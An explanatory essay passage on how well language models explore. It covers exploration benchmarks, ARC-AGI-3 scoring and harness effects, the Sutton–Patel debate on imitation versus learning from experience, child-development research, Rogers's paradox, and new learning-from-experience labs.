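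The "too fast" in the paper's title refers to an analysis of one Llama model. The model's internal activity best predicted its choice in the first layer and tracked uncertainty most strongly in the second, but activity that tracked empowerment did not peak until layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model commits to a choice before it has worked out what an element is good for. This explanation is less convincing than the behavioural results. A correlation in the first layer does not establish that the model decides there. Also, when the researchers switched off the feature linked to uncertainty, most of the model's moves became invalid, so the feature evidently did more than track uncertainty.

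Guides to the game are also easy to find on the web, so some of o1's 177 discoveries may have been recipes in its training data. The written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, contains an example that looks more like exploration. On its 200th attempt, R1 reviewed its earlier combinations and found that it had not tried city with water. It wrote that the two might make a port or harbour, but that it did not know whether the game had such a recipe. It tried the combination, which failed. R1 reached roughly human level overall, but it tried more new combinations that produced nothing than people or o1 did.

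### Finding rewards and collecting them

An agent can score badly because it never found the good options or because it found them and didn't use them. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measured the two losses separately. They placed models in a grid of rooms, described in text, with balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could collect up to three balls before the episode ended, and the layout stayed the same in the next episode. After each episode, a program worked out the best score that anyone could get using only what the agent had seen. If $R^*$ is the best possible score, $K$ is the best score given what the agent knows and $R$ is its actual score, then

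$$R^*-R=(R^*-K)+(K-R)$$

Suppose the best three balls within reach are worth 27 points. The agent has seen enough to collect 19 but collects only 12. Of the 15 points it lost, 8 are due to poor exploration and 7 to not using what it knew. The table gives both losses in the last episode, as shares of the best possible score, and how much of the grid each agent visited:

| Agent | Lost by not exploring | Lost by not collecting | Share of grid visited |
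|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Random movement | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Only the first three models explored better than an agent that moved at random. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet visited less of the grid than the random agent did, because they kept returning to places where they had already found good balls. Grams and colleagues had told the agents to gather information, and an agent can lose points by visiting a new room, so the loss from not collecting is not simply a fault here. Ranking the models by points would have been misleading about how well they explored. Claude collected more than o1-mini on average, 13.1 points against 11.8, but o1-mini had discovered balls worth 19.4 and Claude only 15.0.

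Models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning also tended to explore better. All of them did worse in mazes, where an early turn rules out many later ones.

### Getting stuck on an early success

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, designed three tasks in which a mediocre solution is easy to find and a good one takes more searching:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at one position at a time. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
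- In TreeSearch, it explores a branching tree of rewards. Some branches pay well at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and keep rising.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, which a random setting meets one time in 16.

The models knew the rules, their budget of attempts and that they should find the best solution they could. JafariRaviz and colleagues compared them with rules of thumb that take a few lines of code. For HillSearch, the rule spends 80% of its attempts at random positions spread over the whole range and the rest near the best one found. With 48 attempts and 1 as the best possible score, the averages were:

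| Task | Simple rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5, four short runs | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 nano, four short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| TreeSearch | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The models did worse than the simple rules on every task. A close look at a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed that it found a low hill on the curve and spent most of its attempts nearby. In the tree, it followed whichever branch it had entered to the end. With the switches, it changed only a few at a time, although there is no sign of progress on the four that matter most until all of them are right. In JafariRaviz and colleagues' tests of two models, larger budgets helped the models much less than they helped the simple rules.

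One remedy was to divide the 48 attempts among separate runs that knew nothing of each other and keep the best result. This can't help a perfect explorer, because a single run could make all the same attempts. It can help one that fixes on its first success. Suppose a model finds the peak in 30% of runs with 48 attempts and in 15% of runs with 12. Four short runs then find it with probability

$$1-(1-0.15)^4\approx 0.48$$

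so starting afresh three times is worth more than everything the model would have learned by continuing. Splitting the budget usually helped, though GPT-5 did slightly worse on the switches with four runs.

The other remedy was to replace the full history with a summary every few attempts. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But these summaries listed the gaps between the positions the model had tried and prompted it to consider whether it was stuck, so they did part of the exploring for it. GPT-5 also ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so how it would have done with more reasoning is unknown. More reasoning did not reliably help smaller models. GPT-5 mini scored 0.64 on the tree with minimal reasoning and 0.54 with medium reasoning.

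### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

In all of these tests the model knows what it is looking for. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the model has to work that out. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as doors, so a model gets little help from what people have written about those objects. Each game begins with an easy level, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

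The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, $a$, with the number a typical successful person took, $h$. Thinking doesn't count as an action. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a program that plays these games, gives the score for a completed level as

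$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, but its text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, which fits the version here.) Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose a model completes the first three at half a person's efficiency. It gets

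$$\frac{1+2+3}{15}\times 0.25=10\%$$

Another rule caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels can't make up for failing later ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a model could have scored 1.7% by completing only the first level of each, using twice as many actions as a person. In July, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A model could score 62.7% by winning every game with about a quarter more actions than a person, or by playing some games perfectly and failing the others.

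### How much of the gain is exploration

Astra also scored 99.9% in September, but that figure is not comparable with the 62.7% because the two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model remembers from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness, used for the 99.9%, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result the benchmark supports.

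A model that forgets which experiments it has tried will repeat them, however good it is at thinking of new ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. This is the developer's own account, but it agrees with the effect of summaries on GPT-4 and Qwen.

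Some of the early failure was also visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The imitations are not exact, and the public games are easier than those in the official test. Even so, a model that can discover the rules of a game presented in text may fail at a similar game presented as coloured cells.

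Newer results on ARC Prize's results page are at or near the maximum. GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. ARC Prize uses both harnesses, so these figures may be comparable to the 99.9% rather than the 62.7%. The same page lists much lower scores for some models that do well on static puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where the player infers a rule from examples, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It is apparently much better at working out a rule from evidence someone else has chosen than at playing a game in which it must gather the evidence itself.

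The best models now also explore efficiently, at least as measured by the number of actions they take. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took fewer actions than humans on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But the models are expensive to run. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $470 a game, while people finish most games in a few minutes. ARC Prize also cautions that these are closed puzzles in which the same action always has the same effect. A model never has to repeat an action to find out whether the first result was luck, which is the main difficulty with the two buttons.

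It is unclear how unfamiliar the games still are to models. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring private and made them unlike the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 used the numbers that stand for colours in those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned them. A model trained this way would have less to discover in a new game. It would have learned from its own play rather than from human text, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but its score would be weaker evidence that it can explore something unfamiliar.

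People can also supply a model's method of exploring. In one variant of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built for such games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In June, a small open model won ARC Prize's first competition prize for ARC-AGI-3 by writing and running Python programs to investigate each game. Its designers chose to have it treat games as programming problems, leaving it to choose which programs to write.

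### Exploring unasked

Even ARC-AGI-3 gives the model a reason to explore, because its prompt includes "Your goal is to win." Grams and colleagues told models to explore without mentioning any task. Mistral Large then gave up more points but explored about as well as before, and o1-mini explored less well than when it had a task. This test separates exploration from reward, but the models were still following an instruction to explore.

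One way to test for curiosity without telling a model to be curious is to give it a statement and see whether it responds with a question. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* used this method to get the question rates in the first section. Its guide for the people marking the replies includes an example about the rituals that surround football matches in Brazil. A reply that asks about popular traditions counts as curious, but one that begins "I'm intrigued" and then describes the singing and dancing doesn't, because it asks no question.

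Other measures rely on more prompting. *What Would You Ask When You First Saw $a^2+b^2=c^2$?* (2024) tells a model to imagine being a human who meets a statement for the first time, with no prior knowledge. Other models then score its questions for qualities such as relevance. A high score shows that the model can write what a curious beginner might ask. Borah and colleagues had people choose between a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a curious one, and judge whether the curious question was helpful or annoying. GPT-5 wrote the questions because it was instructed to, so the comparison measures their value to users, not whether a model would ask them unprompted.

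Questionnaires are a common measure of curiosity in people, but a language model's answers to them are poor evidence that curiosity motivates it. A typical questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I like finding out how things work." Pretraining text contains many people's descriptions of their own curiosity. If 80% of the writers who respond to such a statement agree with it, a model lowers its loss by giving agreement a probability of 80%. It would learn to agree with "I like the smell of coffee" in the same way, although it has never smelled any. Later training may change the answer to suit the character that a developer wants its chatbot to have. The answers do show how a model describes itself, which may be worth knowing.

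Questionnaire answers would be better evidence if they predicted what models do. A researcher could give several models the questionnaire, then a task that earns points, with some budget to spare and a locked box nearby that is unrelated to the task. A model would lose a few points by opening the box, as the monkeys gave up some juice to look at the informative cue. If the models that describe themselves as curious opened it more often, the questionnaire would be measuring something beyond style. They might still be imitating stories about people who open forbidden boxes, which are common in the training text. To help check this, the researcher could use a series of boxes, some holding patterns that a model could learn to predict and others holding random numbers. A model that wanted to learn should lose interest in the random ones, while one that was only acting out the story would have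 less reason to tell them apart.

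## The dispute over imitation, children and culture

A model that opened the locked box only because characters in stories do so would be imitating curious people. Richard Sutton thinks that this kind of imitation gives a machine no basis for further learning. He debated the point with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, in the September 2025 episode *Richard Sutton*. Sutton's paper with Silver had allowed for agents that pretrain on human text before they learn from experience. In the interview, he rejected such pretraining even as a starting point, and he and Patel went on to argue over the examples of babies, squirrels and seal hunters.

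### Whether a prior needs a goal

According to Patel, people who build language models usually think that imitating people gives a model a prior, in the form of reasonable ways to approach a problem, and that reinforcement learning can then build on the attempts that succeed. Sutton denied that this was a prior. He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, so there must be something that could make it right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can test a hint from a person. Sutton argued that a language model in a conversation has no goal in the world, so there is no right reply and nothing the model has learned can be a first guess at one.

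Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the tokens. He also denied that language models have a model of the world, arguing that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model what the user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that the model will answer, but it won't be surprised if the user says something else and won't change as a result.

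He is right that a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. But a pretraining corpus includes both sides of many conversations and the results of many experiments. The model has to predict the patient's reply as well as the doctor's question, and training adjusts it when the reply is unexpected.

A learner can acquire a prior without a goal, but needs a goal to check it. Suppose a clerk copies out a railway timetable as typing practice, and her supervisor counts only her typing errors. By Sutton's standard, she has no goal that concerns trains. If she later needs to get to York, she may remember a departure at 9.15, and she can go to the platform to check it. Similarly, DeepSeek's pretrained model could already solve some competition problems before anyone checked its attempts against stored answers.

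Patel makes much the same reply in a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks whether to call the prior a world model or a model of people is a question of words. He cares whether the prior helps a learner start learning from the truth, and he points out that nobody could have used reinforcement learning from scratch to produce the models that won gold at the mathematics olympiad. When Patel raised the olympiad in the interview, Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This answer is awkward for Sutton because his paper with Silver uses a theorem-proving program as its early example of learning from experience.

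Sutton's better argument, which he calls the big world hypothesis, is that the world is too large for anyone to teach a learner everything useful in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how a particular company works. This differs from the ceiling argument because people already know such facts, such as that a client hates phone calls before ten. It differs from the supply argument because more text from the web would not contain them. A language model can keep these facts in its context, but Sutton wants them to go into the weights.

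Patel concedes that developers use most of a model's computing power to run it after training, when it learns nothing lasting. He also thinks animals get far more out of each experience than a single reward at the end. He suspects that some way of training a model during use will fill the gap, but says he is unsure. By December 2025 he was more sceptical of current methods, writing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a humanlike learner is close, training on verifiable outcomes is "doomed".

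### Imitation as a game one token long

Patel also argues that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for a single token. The model guesses the next token and earns a reward for how well it guessed. The mathematics partly supports him. Let $x^*$ be the token that the human author wrote and $p(x^*)$ the probability the model gave it. If the model picked a token at random according to its own probabilities and scored a point for a match, its expected reward would be $p(x^*)$. Reinforcement learning would then change the weights in proportion to

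$$\nabla p(x^*) = p(x^*)\,\nabla\log p(x^*)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Pretraining changes them in proportion to $\nabla\log p(x^*)$. At any one position, the two methods push the model in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push.

That difference is large when the model gives the right token a low probability. If the probability is 0.001, the model needs about a thousand guesses to score one point, so the average push is a thousand times weaker. Pretraining supplies the right token whether or not the model would ever have guessed it, which is why it can cover Jiang's exploration tax so efficiently.

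Another difference favours Sutton. The model's guesses can't affect what it observes, because the next token is always the one the author wrote. A model that predicts "soup" after "she put the kettle on to make some" never finds out what happens when someone tries to make soup in a kettle. It therefore has no reason to make a guess just to gain information. A game one token long leaves out the part of reinforcement learning that calls for exploration.

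### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as computing power became cheaper. The essay ends by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

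Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that many developers of language models treat the essay almost as scripture. He says they judge an idea by whether it improves automatically with more computing power, and assume that language models do. Sutton told Patel that he was less sure, because language models use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Karpathy thinks this criticism is fair, since people write the pretraining text, curate the fine-tuning examples and adjust the mixture of reinforcement learning environments.

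Patel asked why developers couldn't start with human knowledge and then switch to the method that scales. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become too attached to the human knowledge to let go of it. That explanation is about researchers, so it gives no reason to think that starting with human knowledge damages the machine. AlphaGo Master's record doesn't support "always", since it began with human games and still surpassed the best human players, though it later lost to AlphaGo Zero. Sutton said later in the interview that the lesson describes one seventy-year period and may not apply to the next.

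In his essay, Patel defends starting with human text by borrowing Sutskever's comparison of training data to fossil fuel. He argues that civilisation could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and that using coal in between did not lead it to a dead end.

Sutton doesn't object to inheritance itself. He told Patel that every human child has to learn about the world again, whereas a developer could copy what one AI has learned into the next as a starting point. He thinks this would save far more effort than learning from people. Like a pretrained model, the new agent would begin with knowledge it had not gained by its own exploration, but that knowledge would come from an agent that had acted and seen the results, without losing anything by being written down. Sutton also warned that taking in another mind's knowledge could corrupt the mind receiving it.

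### Squirrels, zebras and DNA

Sutton thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He calls language "a small veneer on the surface". He also thinks supervised learning, in which a learner receives examples of the correct action, does not happen in nature. In his view, animals learn without schooling, by seeing which events follow others and what their own actions lead to.

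Karpathy agrees that animals don't learn by supervised learning in the strict sense. An animal may watch a demonstration, but nothing takes control of its muscles and moves them correctly. The nearest case he can think of is a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon. But he denies that animals start from nothing, because evolution has given their brains a powerful starting point over millions of years. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of its birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program would. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He says the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, an imperfect replica of the people who wrote the text.

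In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that evolution passes on a method of learning more than it passes on knowledge. He put human DNA at three gigabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much. DNA therefore can't hold an adult brain's settings the way a file of weights holds a language model's.

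Karpathy accepted most of this. He replied that pretraining fills a model with facts and, separately, builds circuits that let it learn from its context. He values the circuits but suspects the facts do harm, because models rely on them and cope badly with anything unlike the internet. He would like to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

The zebra example is good evidence that capable learners need a starting point, but weaker evidence that text is a suitable one. Evolution works by trial and error, and zebras that ran badly left fewer descendants. A false sentence, however, can stay on the web for decades. Sutton could therefore accept everything Karpathy says about zebras and still reject the internet as a substitute for evolution.

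### What infants do

Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, for example by trying to shape their mouths as their mothers do. Sutton replied that infants in their first six months wave their hands and move their eyes about without any examples of how to do either. He also claimed that psychologists recognise no basic learning process called imitation.

Researchers disagree about whether infants imitate in their first weeks of life. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied an adult who opened his mouth or stuck out his tongue. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found that they were as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one. Meltzoff and his collaborators reanalysed the data in 2018 and argued that a flawed design had hidden some real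 copying of tongue movements. A later review of 336 results found a positive effect on average, but its size varied by research group. In 1996 Susan Jones had suggested that the apparent copying may be an early attempt to explore interesting things with the mouth, since young infants also stick out their tongues at blinking lights.

Stahl and Feigenson (2015) provided some of the best support for Sutton's picture of the infant. They showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, or a toy car that seemed to float in mid-air. Infants who had seen such an event learned new facts about the object more readily than infants who had seen it behave normally, and they chose to play with it instead of a new toy. They also tended to bang the ball on a surface and to drop the car. Each action tested the behavior that had surprised them, and nobody had shown them how to do it. Their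 uncertainty changed what they did next, which is hard to show for most of the AI systems in the earlier sections.

Sutton told Patel that an agent should be rewarded partly for understanding its environment better, which he called a kind of intrinsic motivation. His paper with Silver does not propose this, so on this point the interview is closer than the paper to the evidence on infants.

Older children, however, copy even actions that are plainly useless, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), an adult poked a stick into a hole that had nothing to do with the reward, then used the stick to open a puzzle box. When the box was transparent, so that the poking was plainly useless, chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but three- and four-year-old children kept doing it.

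Children don't copy everything, though. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) cites studies in which children leave out an adult's mistakes and failed attempts. In one experiment it cites, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. About two thirds copied her when her hands had been free, but only about a fifth did when she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. One interpretation is that infants copy an odd method when the adult seems to have chosen it for a reason.

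Sutton is therefore wrong about what psychologists recognise, at least in children past their first birthday, but a narrower version of his claim is correct. A child who hears "ball" has an example of the sound to copy, but not of the muscle movements that produce it, and has to find those by babbling. A language model can skip this step because the token in the text is exactly the output it has to produce.

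### Skills that nobody can work out alone

Patel's main example of human imitation comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, a person has to find the seals, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. No individual could reason through all the steps. People have accumulated small improvements over many generations, and young hunters learn them by copying older hunters. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but that imitation was still "a small thing" on top of trial and error.

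Another of Henrich's examples poses a harder problem for learning from experience. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave part of the pulp to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but not all the poison. A woman who tested the longer procedure by only boiling the roots would save days of work and notice nothing wrong, because the remaining poison can take years to make people ill. She would wrongly conclude that the extra steps were unnecessary, whereas copying her mother without understanding why would keep her family healthy.

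This makes the children's useless poking look more sensible. When some steps matter for reasons nobody can see, a learner who drops every step that has no obvious purpose will eventually drop one that matters.

How much culture matters depends on what one wants to explain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* remarked that Patel was clearly talking about science, mathematics and engineering, whereas Sutton explained only late in the conversation that his model of intelligence was the human infant. Squirrels may well have most of what it takes to learn, but they do not accumulate discoveries from one generation to the next. Humans do, and so far only humans have shown the abilities that Silver and Sutton want from their agents, such as finding new medicines.

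### Gopnik's distinction between transmission and truth

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, agrees with Sutton that language models imitate, but she doesn't regard this as a failed attempt at something else. She and her colleagues group the models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies that give people access to what others have found out. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to markets, where a price summarises the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers without being anybody's opinion.

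Yiu and colleagues distinguish between transmission, which passes a belief on faithfully whether or not it is true, and truth-seeking, which checks beliefs against the world and revises them. Human culture needs both, because someone has to discover something useful before others can benefit from imitating it. If two sources give a bridge's capacity as 20 and 30 tonnes, a language model can weigh their reliability but can't inspect the bridge. The distinction is less sharp than this example suggests, because training on accurate text can reward a model for representing the world correctly. For instance, the best way to predict the next entry in a tide table is to work out the tide.

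To find out what imitation alone could teach, Yiu and colleagues tested models on familiar objects in unfamiliar roles. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options are a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve, a plant pot, which would protect the hand, and a succulent, which is no use. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. When asked instead which object went best with the sleeve, children chose the associated object 88% of the time, and adults 85%. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people on association but much worse on use.

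The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes two. The blocks and the word are new, so nobody can answer from general knowledge. Four-year-olds played with a virtual version and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's actions and results to language models, which had trouble inferring how the machine worked.

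This comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The children could test whatever they were unsure about, while the models received a record of tests someone else had chosen. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) later let newer models choose their own tests. The models reliably discovered rules in which any one block was enough, but often missed rules that required a combination of blocks, even when the evidence was just as good. Adults make the same mistake more often than young children do. The researchers suggest that the models may have inherited this habit from their training data. If so, the models learned the assumptions of people who had mostly stopped exploring. The bias shrank when the researchers had a model list possible rules and eliminate them one at a time.

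In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that making models larger would not turn them into agents that discover how the world works, and that existing systems were very far from matching humans at this. The second claim now looks wrong, at least for games. The best models of late 2026 work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people take. The first claim may still be right, because developers had by then also trained such models extensively by reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone can do. *AI as Social Technology*, from 2026, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is easier to defend, because a model can explore well when told to win a game without having any motive of its own to explore.

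### Levine's cave

Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning at Berkeley, explains the same pattern by where the data came from. Predicting the next token, a simple algorithm, has produced systems with many of the abilities of a human mind. Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, proposes that the models acquire these abilities by copying the human thinking recorded in their training text, rather than by learning as the mind does. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a wall. Language models are likewise trained on internet text, which is a shadow of the human thought that produced it.

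As evidence, Levine contrasts language models with video models, which learn by predicting the next frame. Video shows the physical world directly, but the models trained on it have not learned to reason comparably well. He argues that this is because a camera records events without interpreting them. A person who writes "the shelf collapsed because the screws were too short" has already identified the cause. A language model can copy that analysis, while a video model has to infer the cause from the footage.

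The gap may have other causes. Video takes much more computing power to process than text, and most of each frame is detail that doesn't help predict anything important. Levine's explanation would gain support if video models still lagged after developers had corrected for both problems. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University have used the same image of the cave to argue for the opposite remedy, training models on pictures and video as well as text.

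If Levine is right, a language model has inherited the products of human learning without the learning algorithm that made them. That would be a loss even for a developer who didn't care about curiosity, because people use that algorithm to form concepts about things nobody has yet described.

### When copying stops paying

The amount of imitation a population can sustain is simple to calculate, at least in a model that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988. Each member of the population either learns the correct behaviour independently or copies someone else. Correct behaviour is worth 1 and the effort of learning subtracts, say, 0.3, so a learner always ends up with 0.7. Copiers avoid that effort and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 0.1 chance that the world changes and makes all the old behaviour wrong.

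Let $p$ be the share of copiers in the population and $q$ the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the world has not changed and the person it copied was right. That person was either a learner, who is always right, or another copier, so

$$q=0.9\,\big[(1-p)+p\,q\big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}$$

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average payoff |
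|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is a learner with up-to-date knowledge, so copying has a higher payoff than learning and spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often copy each other, and the behaviour they copy may be several changes out of date. Copying stops spreading when 74% of the population copies, because copying then does no better than learning. The average payoff at that point is 0.7, the same as if nobody copied. It would be highest if about half the population copied, but any learner could then still do better by switching to copying.

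This result is known as Rogers's paradox, because human beings copy constantly and have done very well. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) resolved it by letting copiers check what they copy. Suppose everyone copies first, spends 0.05 on finding out whether the behaviour works, and learns independently only if it doesn't. The copied behaviour still works nine times in ten, so the average payoff is

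$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0.7-0.05=0.92$$

A copier who never checked would get a payoff of 0.90 in this population, so unchecked copying can't spread. If checking reduced a person's payoff by 0.1, some people would stop checking, but the average payoff would still settle at about 0.86.

Unlike copiers in Rogers's population, a model that trains on a physics paper doesn't take the physicist's place, so nothing forces the benefits of copying down to zero. A fixed corpus also gains no new learners, so with a 0.1 chance of change per generation, the share of its contents that is still right falls to 73% after three generations and 66% after four, which is worse than learning. This affects information about prices, laws and software, but not the boiling point of ethanol. Developers can collect newer text, which helps if enough of its writers have found something out themselves. If people increasingly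 ask a model and publish its answer, the next corpus will contain more copies of copies.

The model has no behaviour worth more than 1, so it can't show whether copying leads to discoveries that nobody has made. It is more informative about checking. A language model that suggests a proof and submits it to Lean resembles a copier who checks, since it uses what it has inherited where that works and searches further where it doesn't. With these numbers, checking stops being the better choice for everyone once it takes more than 0.07 off the payoff. Lean can often check a proof in minutes, but checking a new way of preparing cassava may mean years of poor health for somebody, so copying is still wiser there.

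## Attempts since 2025 to build agents that learn from experience

Three projects since 2025 differ widely in how much they rely on copying and how much on checking. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company in London, wants to build a learner that copies nothing from people. Oak Lab, which Richard Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, would let an agent absorb human culture as long as it never stops learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from a pretrained language model and expert demonstrations, then add some trial and error.

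| Project | Human data it keeps | Where the agent's goals come from | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | None, by its investors' account | Presumably a reward set by its designers | None |
| Oak Lab | Any amount, if learning continues | A main reward, plus subtasks the agent sets itself | Some components, but no complete agent |
| Early Experience | Pretraining text and expert demonstrations | Tasks from existing benchmarks | Gains on eight benchmarks |

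### Ineffable Intelligence and its simulated worlds

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

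The most specific public descriptions of Ineffable Intelligence's plan come from investors. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that would acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation, in "a world built to teach it". According to Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, the company's thesis is that human knowledge is the ceiling on intelligence. The plan goes further than Silver's 2025 paper with Sutton, which allowed for agents that pretrain on human text.

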